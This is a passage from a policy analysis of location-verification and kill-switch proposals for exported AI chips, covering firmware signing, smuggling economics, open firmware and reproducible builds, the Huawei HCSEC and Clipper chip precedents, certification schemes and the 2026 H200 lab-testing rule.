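If a chip accepts signed updates, its vendor can change what it does by releasing new firmware. Even if Nvidia's denial is entirely true of today's firmware, it may not be true of next year's. The company could write a version that would not start without a license, sign it and release it as a routine update. Unlike a technical limit that made such an update impossible, a legal ban would protect the buyer only while the government kept it and the vendor obeyed it.

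Signing an update that disables a chip is not enough to stop the chip, because someone has to install the update. Data center operators usually test new versions on a few machines first, and if those machines stopped, the operator would refuse the update and warn others. A hostile update could pass this test by working normally until a set date. Refusing all updates is also difficult, because part of the firmware in recent Nvidia data center GPUs comes with the driver, the software that lets the computer use the chip. A company that needs a newer driver therefore has to install new firmware too.

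Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a read-only service that cannot change a GPU's configuration. That is a useful limit on the monitoring tool, but Nvidia also writes the GPU's driver and signs its firmware. Buyers who fear the US government more than Nvidia will therefore ask what firmware the government could order Nvidia to sign.

This power exists with or without the Chip Security Act, and non-American vendors can have it too. A buyer who moves from Nvidia to Huawei may depend on Huawei's signing key instead of Nvidia's. *D* counts only the US chip's extra shutdown risk, so a latency check should add little to *D* if the buyer can see that it creates no new way to stop the chip. Three design changes would help show this.

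The chip could require both the maker and the owner to sign every firmware update, so that nobody could change the firmware without the owner's consent. Urgent security fixes would then have to wait for each owner's approval, and an owner who lost the signing key could not update at all. Consent also offers little protection if the owner cannot tell what an update does. Published code and reproducible builds could help owners check.

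The vendor could promise that a chip will keep working on its current firmware, with no expiry date and no penalty. This removes the pressure to accept an unwanted update, but it leaves known flaws in place. If one of those flaws let an owner forge the chip's attestation, smugglers would choose to stay on that version. The attestation sent to the landmark server includes the firmware version. Commerce could let honest owners keep flawed firmware on condition that they switch from latency checks to on-site audits. The promise doesn't have to include a right to downgrade, which chipmakers block so that attackers can't reinstall a version with a known flaw.

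**Separating the reporting function from the chip's controls.** The circuit that signs location replies could be built with no connection to the parts that govern power, speed and startup. Faulty or malicious reporting code could then give a wrong answer or no answer, but it could not stop the chip. On existing chips, the same security hardware generally handles both keys and startup, so full separation needs a new design. The June amendment explicitly does not require hardware changes for location checks, and a one-year deadline would be too short for a redesign anyway. A separate plug-in module would be quicker to produce, but a smuggler could leave it at the declared site and send the GPU to China. The reporting circuit therefore has to be inside the chip or impossible to detach from it.

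A contract could cover some of the remaining risk. The cloud company in the first section saw an 8% chance of a shutdown costing $1 billion, an expected loss of $80 million. If the vendor promised $400 million in compensation, the expected loss would fall to $48 million. But vendors normally exclude government orders from such promises, and this buyer fears a shutdown ordered by a government.

### What enforcement gives up

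Leaving out remote disablement makes smuggling more profitable than it would be with a working kill switch. In an invented example, a smuggler buys chips for $30,000 each, can resell them in China for $50,000, a gain of $20,000 a chip, and plans two more orders of the same size. If the seller finds out and refuses those orders, the smuggler loses $40,000 in future profit for each chip in the current order. If a latency check flags enough chips to cause such a refusal 10% of the time, the expected loss is $4,000 a chip.

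Chinese buyers will pay less for a chip with a kill switch because it may stop working. If the resale price drops in proportion to that risk, the smuggler's later orders would sell at the same lower price, so losing them would cost the smuggler less. Once the price is below $30,000, losing them would cost the smuggler nothing.

| Mechanism | Resale price | Purchase price | Expected loss of later profit | Smuggler's expected gain |
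|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Flag only | $50,000 | $30,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Flag, and half of diverted chips stop | $25,000 | $30,000 | $0 | −$5,000 |
| Flag, and a tenth of diverted chips stop | $45,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |

With these numbers, smuggling remains very profitable if chips are only flagged, but a kill switch that works half the time makes it unprofitable. Flags would have the same effect only if half of diverted orders led to refusals, instead of a tenth. A government that gives up disablement therefore needs investigators and sellers who act on the flags, and BIS has few staff for this.

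The last row matters because smugglers would try to defeat the switch. They could keep chips offline so that no command can reach them, or pay someone to remove the lock. A boot lock would be harder to avoid than a remote command, but honest buyers would fear it most.

In 2022, Russian soldiers took nearly $5 million worth of farm equipment from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya. The thieves then found that the machines had been locked remotely, CNN reported. CNN's source said that consultants were trying to bypass the lock for the thieves, and that the machines would be worth money as parts even if the consultants failed. The lock still hurt the thieves, and a dealer's customers may accept one because it protects them from theft. A remote lock on AI chips would instead protect US export policy, and Washington might use it against the foreign cloud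 company that bought them.

Disablement adds nothing to verification value, which measures only whether someone notices the diversion. It can also hinder an investigation, because a smuggler whose chip suddenly stops working learns that someone has noticed. Flagging the chip quietly gives investigators time to find out who else is involved. They can match the chip's identity to its export record, then trace the distributor, the reseller and the other chips each handled. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that BIS has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Even country-level locations would let it separate chips that are very unlikely to be smuggled from those that deserve a closer look.

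A flag also changes the seller's legal position, because US export rules forbid a company to proceed with a sale when it knows that a violation is about to occur. A distributor who has learned that a customer's last 200 chips never sent a response from Malaysia will find it hard to claim ignorance about the next 200, and has good reason to refuse the order.

Mistakes also do less harm without remote disablement. In the earlier example of 250,000 monitored chips, a careful system still flagged about 250 legitimate ones. If the system only checked latency, the owners of those chips would have to answer questions. Automatic shutdown would stop all 250 working chips, and losing even one can interrupt a training run that uses thousands.

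### What the check should send

A mechanism that cannot disable chips can still leak a customer's data. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence as a way to monitor power use, utilization, memory bandwidth, temperature and errors across a customer's machines, with the data going to a portal that Nvidia hosts. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server telemetry (automatic readings from the machines) and signal delays. A cloud company may want its own engineers to have the performance readings but not want its supplier to see how busy each machine is.

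A latency check needs only the chip's identity, its firmware version and the time the reply took, not those readings. A rule could require those three items and let the owner switch off the rest, which fits Nvidia's description of the data as "customer managed and customizable."

Limiting the data reduces the damage a leak could do. The cloud company in the first section estimated that a leak would cost it $500 million and had a 3% chance of happening, so *L* was $15 million. If a leak of locations alone would cost it $50 million, *L* falls to $1.5 million and the right-hand side falls from $105 million to $91.5 million. Staying was worth $100 million, so the company now stays, even though it fears a shutdown as much as before. This works only if the company believes that the chip sends nothing else.

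A landmark can also record just a pass or fail, however precisely it has to time a chip's reply. BIS would learn that a passing chip was outside any forbidden country but would not receive its coordinates. Coordinates would be of limited help to investigators, because the check is too imprecise to tell two data centers in the same city apart and exporters have often already declared the site to BIS. The operator could keep the exact timings for a few weeks so that an owner could dispute a failure, then delete them.

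Checks also don't have to be constant. If chips stay in use for four years, a monthly check would detect a missing one about half a month late on average, or about 1% of its working life. The operator should choose the time at random, since a fixed date would let a smuggler prepare, and repeat the check over the next few days if the chip fails. Daily checks would find missing chips sooner, but they would also create a record of when the owner installs machines and takes them offline. Weekly or monthly checks seem enough for most sites, with more frequent ones where earlier results look suspicious.

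### Who keeps the record

Buyers would most trust the owner to hold the results. The landmark could sign each result and return it to the owner, who would show them to an auditor on request. The signature would prevent the owner from altering a result, and numbering the results would reveal any that were missing. But BIS would learn of a diversion only when it asked, so it would get leads late or not at all.

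Vendors already hold such data, which makes them the cheapest choice, but they also earn money from customers they might have to report. Buyers worry that a supplier that decides who gets scarce chips would also see how each customer's fleet was growing. According to Martin, Nvidia announced a new team for national security and global intelligence on the same day it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds. That announcement may reassure Congress more than it reassures foreign customers.

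CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would keep the data away from the vendor's sales staff. It would do less to reassure a buyer who distrusts the US government, because BIS would choose the operator.

BIS could also keep the record itself. Rehman wants the Act's optional register of locations and users to become compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future AI treaty. The June amendment would extend export control law's confidentiality rules to the Act. Those rules generally keep license information from the public but let the responsible congressional committees request it. A foreign company might accept an export official knowing where its chips are but object to a committee chairman having the list during a trade dispute.

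Whether a vendor or an independent operator holds the data matters less for protecting buyers than it appears to, because Commerce could probably demand information for its register from either. Under the amendment, Commerce would decide by rule how companies share the data, and would have to be flexible where a country's privacy or data localization laws require it. Those rules could limit the register to a pass or fail result for each chip and set a date for deleting the timings, after which nobody could hand them over.

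## Open firmware that buyers can inspect

A promise that a chip has no off switch, or that it sends out only its identity and firmware version, reassures only a buyer who can check it. To confirm that a feature is absent, the buyer has to account for everything in the chip. Open firmware, whose source code anyone can read, lets the buyer do part of this.

To rule out hidden functions, the buyer has to establish that the published source code is complete, that it compiles to the firmware the maker ships, that the chip runs that firmware, and that the hardware has no undisclosed functions of its own.

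### From source code to silicon

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the instructions that a machine runs. Someone reading the source can look for a command that stops the chip or a routine that sends out data, but will miss anything the maker left out of it. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. The program was open source, but the script that activated the backdoor was only in the packages prepared for release, and the rest of the backdoor was disguised as test data. Freund noticed it because remote logins had become about half a second slower.

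A complete inspection also has to cover firmware outside the GPU. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that runs its own firmware and lets administrators turn the machine off remotely.

A reproducible build lets buyers check that a binary was made from the published source. The maker publishes the source, the exact compiler version and the build instructions, and removes anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps. Anyone who follows the instructions should then get the same binary, bit for bit. Buyers can compare binaries by their hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of the file changes. With chip firmware, they have to leave the signature out of the comparison because only the maker can produce it.

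A buyer who compiles ordinary software and runs the result does not need to compare it with the maker's copy. The comparison is needed for firmware because the chip runs only the copy the maker has signed. A match shows that the signed copy corresponds to the source code, but the source code may still contain an undiscovered flaw. A corrupted compiler could also insert the same backdoor into everyone's copy, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson demonstrated in 1984.

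Attestation lets a buyer check which firmware a chip loaded. When the chip starts, its security hardware hashes the firmware. When the buyer later sends a new random number, the hardware signs it together with the hash, and the buyer compares the signed hash with the hash of its own build. The check works only if the hashing circuit reports the true hash, and it does not show whether an attacker has since taken control through a bug.

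Hardware is the hardest part to check. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy published a test in which they compared electron microscope images of four chips with design files that colleagues had altered in 40 places. They found 37 of the differences. The three they missed were all on the most advanced chip, which was made with a 28-nanometer process. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a far finer process and have 208 billion transistors. The method also destroys the chip it examines and requires the maker's design files, which Nvidia does not publish.

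### What Fleet Intelligence opens to inspection

Non-US neoclouds must now use Fleet Intelligence. Its most accessible part is the agent, a program that runs on the host computer containing the GPUs. Nvidia (2026) released the agent under a license that lets anyone read, change and compile it. Buyers can also test what the agent collects, because Nvidia's *Usage* describes an offline mode that writes the data to local files. It also describes a command that deletes the agent's credentials and stops it from sending anything to Nvidia. The agent sends data every minute by default, but Nvidia's *Configuration* lists settings that leave out performance metrics, events, machine information or health checks.

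These features give a buyer good evidence about whether data leaks through the agent. Nvidia calls the agent read-only, but users who follow its instructions start the program with administrator rights. "Read-only" therefore seems to describe what the code does rather than a limit set by the operating system, so a buyer would need to read the code to confirm that the agent is read-only.

The agent depends on the software below it. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, a GPU's readings pass through the driver, a library called NVML, and then a monitoring program called DCGM to the agent. Nvidia describes DCGM as open source, but Nvidia's *RPM Installation* requires a DCGM package with "proprietary" in its name. Since 2022, Nvidia has published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, but it still supplies the firmware that this driver loads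 onto the GPU only as a binary.

Passing attestation shows that a GPU is running firmware that Nvidia released, but the firmware is closed, so the buyer still doesn't know what it does. The GPU signs its evidence, and the agent passes it to an Nvidia server, which compares it with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware. The server then returns a pass or a fail. Using another company's service may not add an independent check. Intel's service forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's server and copies the result into its own certificate, although Intel's documentation also mentions a verifier that runs locally.

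The location estimate is even harder to inspect. None of the agent's listed components refers to location. An operator can label a machine with a "compute zone" when enrolling it, but that label is only the operator's own claim. Nvidia's servers therefore probably calculate the location, so a neocloud that got a wrong result could not find the error by reading the agent's code.

| Part | Can outsiders read the source? | What a buyer can learn |
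|---|---|---|
| Agent on the host computer | Yes | Which data the agent collects and sends |
| Client for querying the service | Yes | How to retrieve the company's own records |
| DCGM monitoring program | In part | How some of the readings reach the agent |
| Driver | In part | How the operating system communicates with the GPU |
| GPU firmware | No | Whether it matches an Nvidia release |
| Nvidia's servers | No | The results they return |
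| Chip hardware | No | Nothing directly |

The published agent therefore affects *L*, the expected loss from a leak, much more than *D*, the expected loss from a shutdown. Staying with the US chip would cost the cloud company in the first section an expected $105 million, against benefits of $100 million. Suppose reading the agent's code convinces the company that the chance of a leak is 1%, not 3%. *L* drops from $15 million to $5 million, the total drops to $95 million, and the company stays. But if it had to spend $6 million on engineers to read the code, the total would be $101 million and it would leave. If twenty buyers split the cost of that review, each would pay $300,000.

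### Huawei's source code in Banbury

Nvidia could let outsiders read its firmware and still be unable to show that the code they read was the code running on its chips. The British government had this problem with Huawei, which supplied equipment to the country's telephone networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the center, but its staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. By the end of 2018, HCSEC had 38 staff and was evaluating 39 products a year.

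The government had always intended to confirm that the code inspected in Banbury was the same code running in British networks. This was still impossible more than eight years after the center opened, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Huawei had supplied four products for a trial. HCSEC could rebuild the software for one of them, a broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that the networks lacked. HCSEC had not finished checking the other three.

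The causes were ordinary engineering faults. Huawei compiled software on virtual machines that still held code from earlier builds, some of its compilers gave different results each time, and components with the same version number had different contents. British officials had demanded better version control in 2010, and Huawei had rejected HCSEC's findings about many of these problems in 2016. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Untidy engineering alone can therefore prevent a maker from proving what its product runs.

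The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records that Huawei provided eight builds during 2020 that the center could easily link to their source code. Huawei also promised to do this for every official release of carrier equipment sold in Britain from December 2020. The board still found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software that year. It had warned in 2019 that matching source code to binaries gives no assurance of quality or security.

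A rule for AI chips could avoid some of this by requiring reproducible builds from the first version of the location code. Changing the build process for one small new program is much easier than repairing the process behind a range of telecoms products.

The effect on sales is harder to judge. British operators kept buying from Huawei for most of the decade, and inspection may have helped make that politically acceptable. But in July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC was concerned that new US sanctions would prevent it from sufficiently assuring the security of some products. Years of access to source code could not protect Huawei from a change in US policy, and inspection has the same limit for American chip companies when buyers fear future changes in that policy.

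### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Attestation depends on the root of trust, the circuit that holds a chip's secret key and hashes its firmware. Two projects have published complete designs for such circuits, so outsiders can inspect the hardware plans as well as the code.

Google and several partners announced OpenTitan in 2019. The nonprofit company lowRISC, based in Cambridge, England, manages the project. In February 2024 the partners announced the first commercial chip, a separate security chip that sits on a circuit board and can check other components' firmware at startup. A smuggler could separate it from the GPU, so it is a poor fit for a location check. The project also has a version that designers can build into larger chips.

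In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a block designed to be built into processors, including GPUs. It hashes the firmware at startup, derives keys from a secret unique to the chip, and signs the result. A smuggler could not separate it from the GPU, and buyers could inspect the design of the component that attestation relies on.

It is harder to name an AI chip that uses either design. OpenTitan's first chip is a security controller, not part of an AI processor. Nvidia's description of attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin refers to an Nvidia root of trust and does not mention Caliptra. AMD has said it plans to build Caliptra into its products. A buyer who wants an open root of trust should ask whether the specific chip has one, since a company can support an open design and still ship chips without it.

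Even a GPU with Caliptra would be mostly closed. Caliptra's open circuit could reliably sign the hash of firmware that nobody outside the company had read. The buyer would also have to trust the factory to build the published design without adding anything.

### Location code as a target for attackers

Any new code can contain a flaw, and critics of the Chip Security Act argue that location code would give attackers a new way into valuable machines. O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that American government and military systems would use the same chips as foreign buyers. An attacker who found a flaw could learn where those chips were or disable them. Older chips could remain vulnerable for years. O'Grady's argument is partly about the kill switches that departments would have studied under the 2025 bill, but a serious bug could let an attacker disable even a chip that has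 no kill switch.

Dalton of the R Street Institute identifies two targets for attackers. One is the trusted execution environment, an area of the chip that protects data and keys even from the server's own operating system. Dalton argues that connecting it to a network would defeat its purpose. The other is the network of landmark servers, which would have a path to every chip it checks. CSET considered putting the location signature in software, which is cheap but insecure, or in hardware, which is secure but cannot help with chips already sold. It recommended firmware, which Dalton calls the least bad of the three.

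The Heartbleed bug supports this concern. It was in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. OpenSSL had a "heartbeat" feature that, much like a latency check, let one computer send another a short message and get it back. OpenSSL did not verify the message length that the sender stated, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next in the other computer's memory, sometimes including its private keys. The code had been public since 2012, but nobody announced the flaw until April 2014.

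Publication alone is therefore a weak defense, but a location program can be much simpler than OpenSSL. It could accept only a 32-byte random number, the size Nvidia's attestation already uses, and return only a fixed-length signature. Without a length field to falsify, the mistake that caused Heartbleed could not occur. The program would also be short enough for a reviewer to check every line. It should be far shorter than seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines that researchers mathematically proved in 2009 to behave as its specification requires.

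The network connection is also a smaller change than Dalton suggests. The server's CPU can relay the messages, so the GPU needs no internet connection of its own. Blackwell chips under Fleet Intelligence already sign attestation evidence every 24 hours by default, and the host computer sends it out. A location check would mainly need a faster version of this exchange. A buyer could add a relay that blocked any message of the wrong size, but each 0.1 milliseconds it added to the round trip would add 10 km to the radius of the circle around the landmark.

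Limiting message size also reduces the damage from a hidden function that nobody finds. If 10,000 chips each sent one 5-kilobyte message a day, or 50 megabytes in total, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 55 years. But an encryption key is only a few dozen bytes and would fit in a single message, so buyers would still want to read the code that writes the message.

The critics are partly right. On existing chips, the location code would probably run on the same security hardware that holds the keys, so a bad enough bug could expose the keys. Every chip of that model would have the same bug until its owner installed a fix. Attackers could also flood the landmark servers with traffic, making thousands of chips fail the check even though they are where they should be. The operator could treat a failure across a region as a network problem, but smugglers might use the interruption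 to move chips. These risks are a good reason to test the code on a small number of machines before requiring it on all of them.

Publishing only the location code would be easier for Nvidia than publishing all its firmware, which contains trade secrets. Buyers could confirm that the new code had no command to stop the chip. They would learn nothing about the rest of the firmware, but they already run that firmware without a mandate. Only the new code matters for judging what the Chip Security Act adds to *D*, provided that it cannot call hidden functions elsewhere in the chip.

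### What smugglers gain from published code

Smugglers can read published code too, but the code does not reveal the chip's private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies protecting that key as the main security problem for remote location checks. Cryptographers usually design systems to stay secure even if an opponent knows everything except the secret key, and a location check can be designed the same way.

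Publishing the host agent's source code hardly helps smugglers, because they control the computer it runs on and could alter the program even if Nvidia kept the source secret. A well-designed check relies on the GPU's signature, which an altered agent cannot forge without the key. An operator can also turn off Fleet Intelligence's attestation with a documented setting, without altering code.

Publishing firmware carries more risk. An attacker who has the chip can try to extract its key by disturbing the power supply at the moment the chip uses the key. The source code could help the attacker find that moment, and it could also reveal ordinary bugs. But secrecy has not reliably prevented such discoveries. In 2018, hackers revealed a flaw in the unpublished startup code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. The flaw was another failure to check a message's length, and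 it was in permanent memory, so Nvidia could not repair consoles already sold.

The landmark operator can keep some information secret, such as the dates of random checks and the failure patterns that trigger an investigation, without asking buyers to trust hidden code on their chips. The servers' positions are less sensitive. Dalton warns that smugglers could place chips where location estimates are ambiguous, but a chip there would fail a check that requires it to prove it is near its declared site. The main exception is a site so close to a border that the operator has to accept a circle extending into a forbidden country.

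Whether publishing the firmware helps enforcement overall depends on how many buyers it keeps. In a hypothetical example, closed firmware flags 60% of diverted chips and covers 70% of the market, for a verification value of 0.42 (0.60 × 0.70). Publishing it helps smugglers, which cuts detection to 55%, but also keeps more buyers, which raises coverage to 80% and the value to 0.44. If coverage rose only to 75%, the value would fall to about 0.41, and the government would do better to keep the firmware closed.

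## Independent testing and who buyers believe

Most companies that buy AI chips have no engineers who can read firmware, and a chipmaker may refuse to publish it. An outside tester can read the firmware under a confidentiality agreement and report what it does. Whether the buyer believes the report depends largely on who chose the tester.

### What a tester can certify

A tester can certify that a mechanism finds diverted chips, that it does nothing else, or that a particular shipment matches the design that passed the tests.

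BIS and Congress need to know that the mechanism finds diverted chips. Testers have to try to cheat it, for example by secretly moving chips and paying attackers to fool the landmark servers. If the mechanism flagged all 60 independent attempts, testers could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.05). The attempts should use different tricks, since repeating one would add little evidence.

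Buyers need to know that the security mechanism does nothing beyond its stated purpose. A tester can read the code, record everything the chip sends, and look for commands that slow or stop it.

Both sides need to know that the shipment matches the tested design. A buyer could otherwise receive chips with extra code, and an exporter could leave the location check out of some chips. Attestation can compare the firmware on every chip with the tested version. A lab has to take chips out of the shipment to check their hardware. If someone had altered 1% of a large shipment, a random sample of 50 chips would include an altered one only 39% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take a sample of about 300. The lab would still have to recognize the alteration.

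### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government asked outside experts to vouch for the Clipper chip, a device that encrypted phone calls but let the police listen in with legal authorization. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, designed the system in a hurry. AT&T had announced a telephone encryption device the year before, and officials feared that criminals would use it. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that officials persuaded AT&T to use Clipper instead and agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

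Each Clipper chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave one to each of two escrow agents. Before two chips could exchange encrypted speech, they had to exchange a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the call's temporary key encrypted with the chip's permanent key (80 bits), and a checksum for detecting errors (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole block with another key, which all the chips shared. Police who had tapped a call could decrypt the block and read the serial number. They could then get both parts of the chip's permanent key from the escrow agents and use them to recover the call's temporary key.

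The chips encrypted calls with Skipjack, an algorithm that the NSA kept secret. Anyone who knew it could have built a device that worked with Clipper phones but didn't give the police access to the calls. The secrecy made cryptographers suspicious, so NIST invited 11 experts to examine the algorithm, but six declined. The reviewers needed security clearances and could publish their conclusions but not the algorithm's details.

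In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, the five who accepted (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack in the next 30 to 40 years. Its keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard algorithm of the time, so there were 2²⁴ times as many to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for trying every Skipjack key to cost what trying every DES key cost in 1993. The experts also concluded that Skipjack would remain strong if its design became public.

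They reached these conclusions in about five weeks. The designer explained the whole algorithm to them, and they ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer with help from NSA staff. A full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they mainly reviewed the one the NSA had already done. They left the key escrow system, parts of which were still unfinished, to a later report.

The next spring, Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that users could defeat the escrow system by sending a fake access block. The NSA had supplied a card containing a related chip and agreed that Blaze could publish the results. The receiving chip rejected blocks from earlier calls and blocks with even one wrong bit. But it could not check the serial number or the encrypted key, because it did not have the other chip's permanent key. It relied entirely on the checksum, which had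 only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random blocks to a chip until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts. The call would have Skipjack's full protection, and the police would learn nothing from the block.

NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic objective of giving users security while allowing lawful wiretaps. This was true for people who didn't tamper with their devices, but criminals had the most reason to do so. A location check would have the same weakness if smugglers could fake it.

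Few buyers wanted Clipper. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it, and the government eventually abandoned the system. The NSA published Skipjack in June 1998, and the five experts turned out to have been right about the algorithm. In *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported that after a week's work they could break a version with three of its 320 XOR operations (simple combinations of bits) removed, but not Skipjack itself.

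Their review had little chance of winning over buyers because it dealt with only one of their objections. Blaze remembers people also asking how the government would protect its store of keys, and why they should buy expensive hardware when ordinary software would soon encrypt calls. Even on Skipjack, the public had to take the experts' word because nobody else could see what they had seen. One of the five, David Maher, worked for AT&T on the telephone device that used the chip, and another worked at Sandia, a government laboratory. A skeptical buyer would have noticed these ties, though nothing suggests that they affected the findings.

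No reviewer could have removed the main objection to Clipper, because the chip's stated purpose was to give the government access. A location check is different if, as CAIS Action Fund maintains, it cannot read the owner's data and the reports to Congress are unclassified. Testing would then have a better chance of reassuring buyers than it had in 1993, because buyers most fear a hidden extra function, which a tester can look for. Someone would still have to examine the version that the vendor ships.

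### What existing schemes examine

Common Criteria is the best-known international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. A vendor or an industry group writes down what a product should protect and against whom. A licensed laboratory tests the product against that description, and a national authority issues the certificate. More than 30 countries, including the United States, Malaysia and Singapore but not China, recognize one another's certificates, at least for the less demanding levels of testing. A Malaysian cloud company might therefore accept a certificate that its own government recognizes.

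A Common Criteria certificate covers only the claims in the document the product is tested against. If those claims did not mention disabling the chip remotely, a chip with a kill switch could pass. A government that wanted to reassure buyers would have to write "the location code cannot slow or stop the chip" into the requirements.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data centers, runs a firmware review program called Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), which Microsoft and Google helped create. A vendor hires a reviewer from an approved list and gives it the source code (Open Compute Project, *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement*, 2023). The most basic review looks for bugs, secret passwords left in the code and ways around the check on firmware signatures. A more demanding review also covers the boundaries between parts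 of the chip, and the most demanding one adds physical attacks. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), an approved reviewer describes disturbing a device's main chip to get past its startup checks, and quickly showing that such an attack was plausible.

Every review must also describe any function for remote updates, remote management or "command and control." That description is the most useful part for a buyer worried about a kill switch. But the short public report mainly lists the vulnerabilities found and their severity. The detailed report normally goes only to the vendor under a confidentiality agreement, so a buyer would have to ask for the relevant pages.

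S.A.F.E. has no pass or fail, and the vendor decides whether to publish anything. A reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if the vendor withholds too much information. The Open Compute Project has since added baseline requirements called S.O.L.I.D. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a S.A.F.E. report can now confirm that a product meets these requirements, whereas before it could confirm only that a review had taken place. Neither scheme tests whether a location check catches smugglers.

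There is no clear public record of an outside review covering all the firmware of an AI accelerator (a GPU or other processor built for AI). The nearest case is AMD's MI300X. Bryankel (2023) wrote in a Microsoft blog post, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, that AMD was among the first companies to "prototype publishing" a short audit of this GPU line. It is unclear from this wording whether AMD later published a final report. NCC Group, a security company, published a review of the firmware for Caliptra, the open root of trust, but Caliptra is only one block of a larger chip.

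Neither Common Criteria nor S.A.F.E. includes visits to check where the chips are. IAPS proposes that accredited export auditors do this. An importer would have to hire an auditor to make random visits to data centers and report suspected diversion to BIS. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalize auditors that did not follow them. Accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS and TÜV could apply.

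Outside auditors would ease the load on BIS's small staff. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide for all controlled products. IAPS estimates, with high uncertainty, that three people could set up the auditor program in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. A Malaysian company might also prefer a visit from a Swiss inspection firm to one from an American official. But Avellar and Grunewald note that no accreditation system for such auditors exists yet.

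### The test for H200s going to China

One US export rule already requires independent testing of AI chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licenses for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, provided that a third-party lab tests every shipment (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

The lab must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It cannot own part of the exporter, the customer or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export except its fee. The exporter chooses the lab and must tell BIS which one it chose, but does not have to make the lab's name public. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason.

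The lab samples each batch and measures total processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of the chip's connections to other chips, and the amount of memory in its package. It must confirm that none exceeds the figure in the license application. To qualify, a chip needs a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that these limits stand in for how useful a chip is for training advanced AI. The H200 is well below both, at about 15,800 and 4,800.

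These measurements protect the US government from an exporter that ships chips more powerful than it declared. A Chinese customer worries instead that a chip will be slower than promised or do something it should not. A chip with a dormant kill switch would run at the declared speed and pass the tests. A press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security described the testing as covering "performance and security," but the rule lists no security test. The rule requires the lab to confirm the "functions" described in the application, but an exporter hiding a function is unlikely to describe it there.

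The lab visit also has a financial purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) links the detour through the United States to the 25% tariff that the government can charge only if the chips enter the country.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) judged the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. That seems too harsh for the lab test, because BIS could buy the same chip and repeat the measurements. The criticism fits the exporter's other promises better. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, points out that the Commerce Department would struggle to disprove, for example, an exporter's claim that sales to China had not delayed American orders.

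There is little direct evidence of what Chinese buyers think of the test. ByteDance and Tencent accepted their first H200s in August 2026, after the rule took effect, but they wanted the chips and could not get them without the lab test. The best clue to Chinese opinion is from a month before the rule, when Asia Times reported observers' view that Beijing cared less about Nvidia's ability to locate chips than about whether anyone could independently verify that they had no kill switch. Jin Mei, a writer based in Guangdong, argued that Nvidia's assurances were not enough. These commentators are not chip buyers, but they wanted a test for hidden functions, and the test required by the January rule measures only speed and memory.

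Sending the chips through the United States may have made buyers more suspicious. In August 2025, Windows Central's *We don't install secret tracking devices in our products* covered a report that US officials had been adding trackers to some shipments of AI chips. Nvidia denied installing any itself. A buyer who believed the report would see a stop at an American lab as another chance to tamper with the chips. Sealed packaging and a second inspection on arrival would help, but the rule requires neither.

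### Why the choice of tester matters

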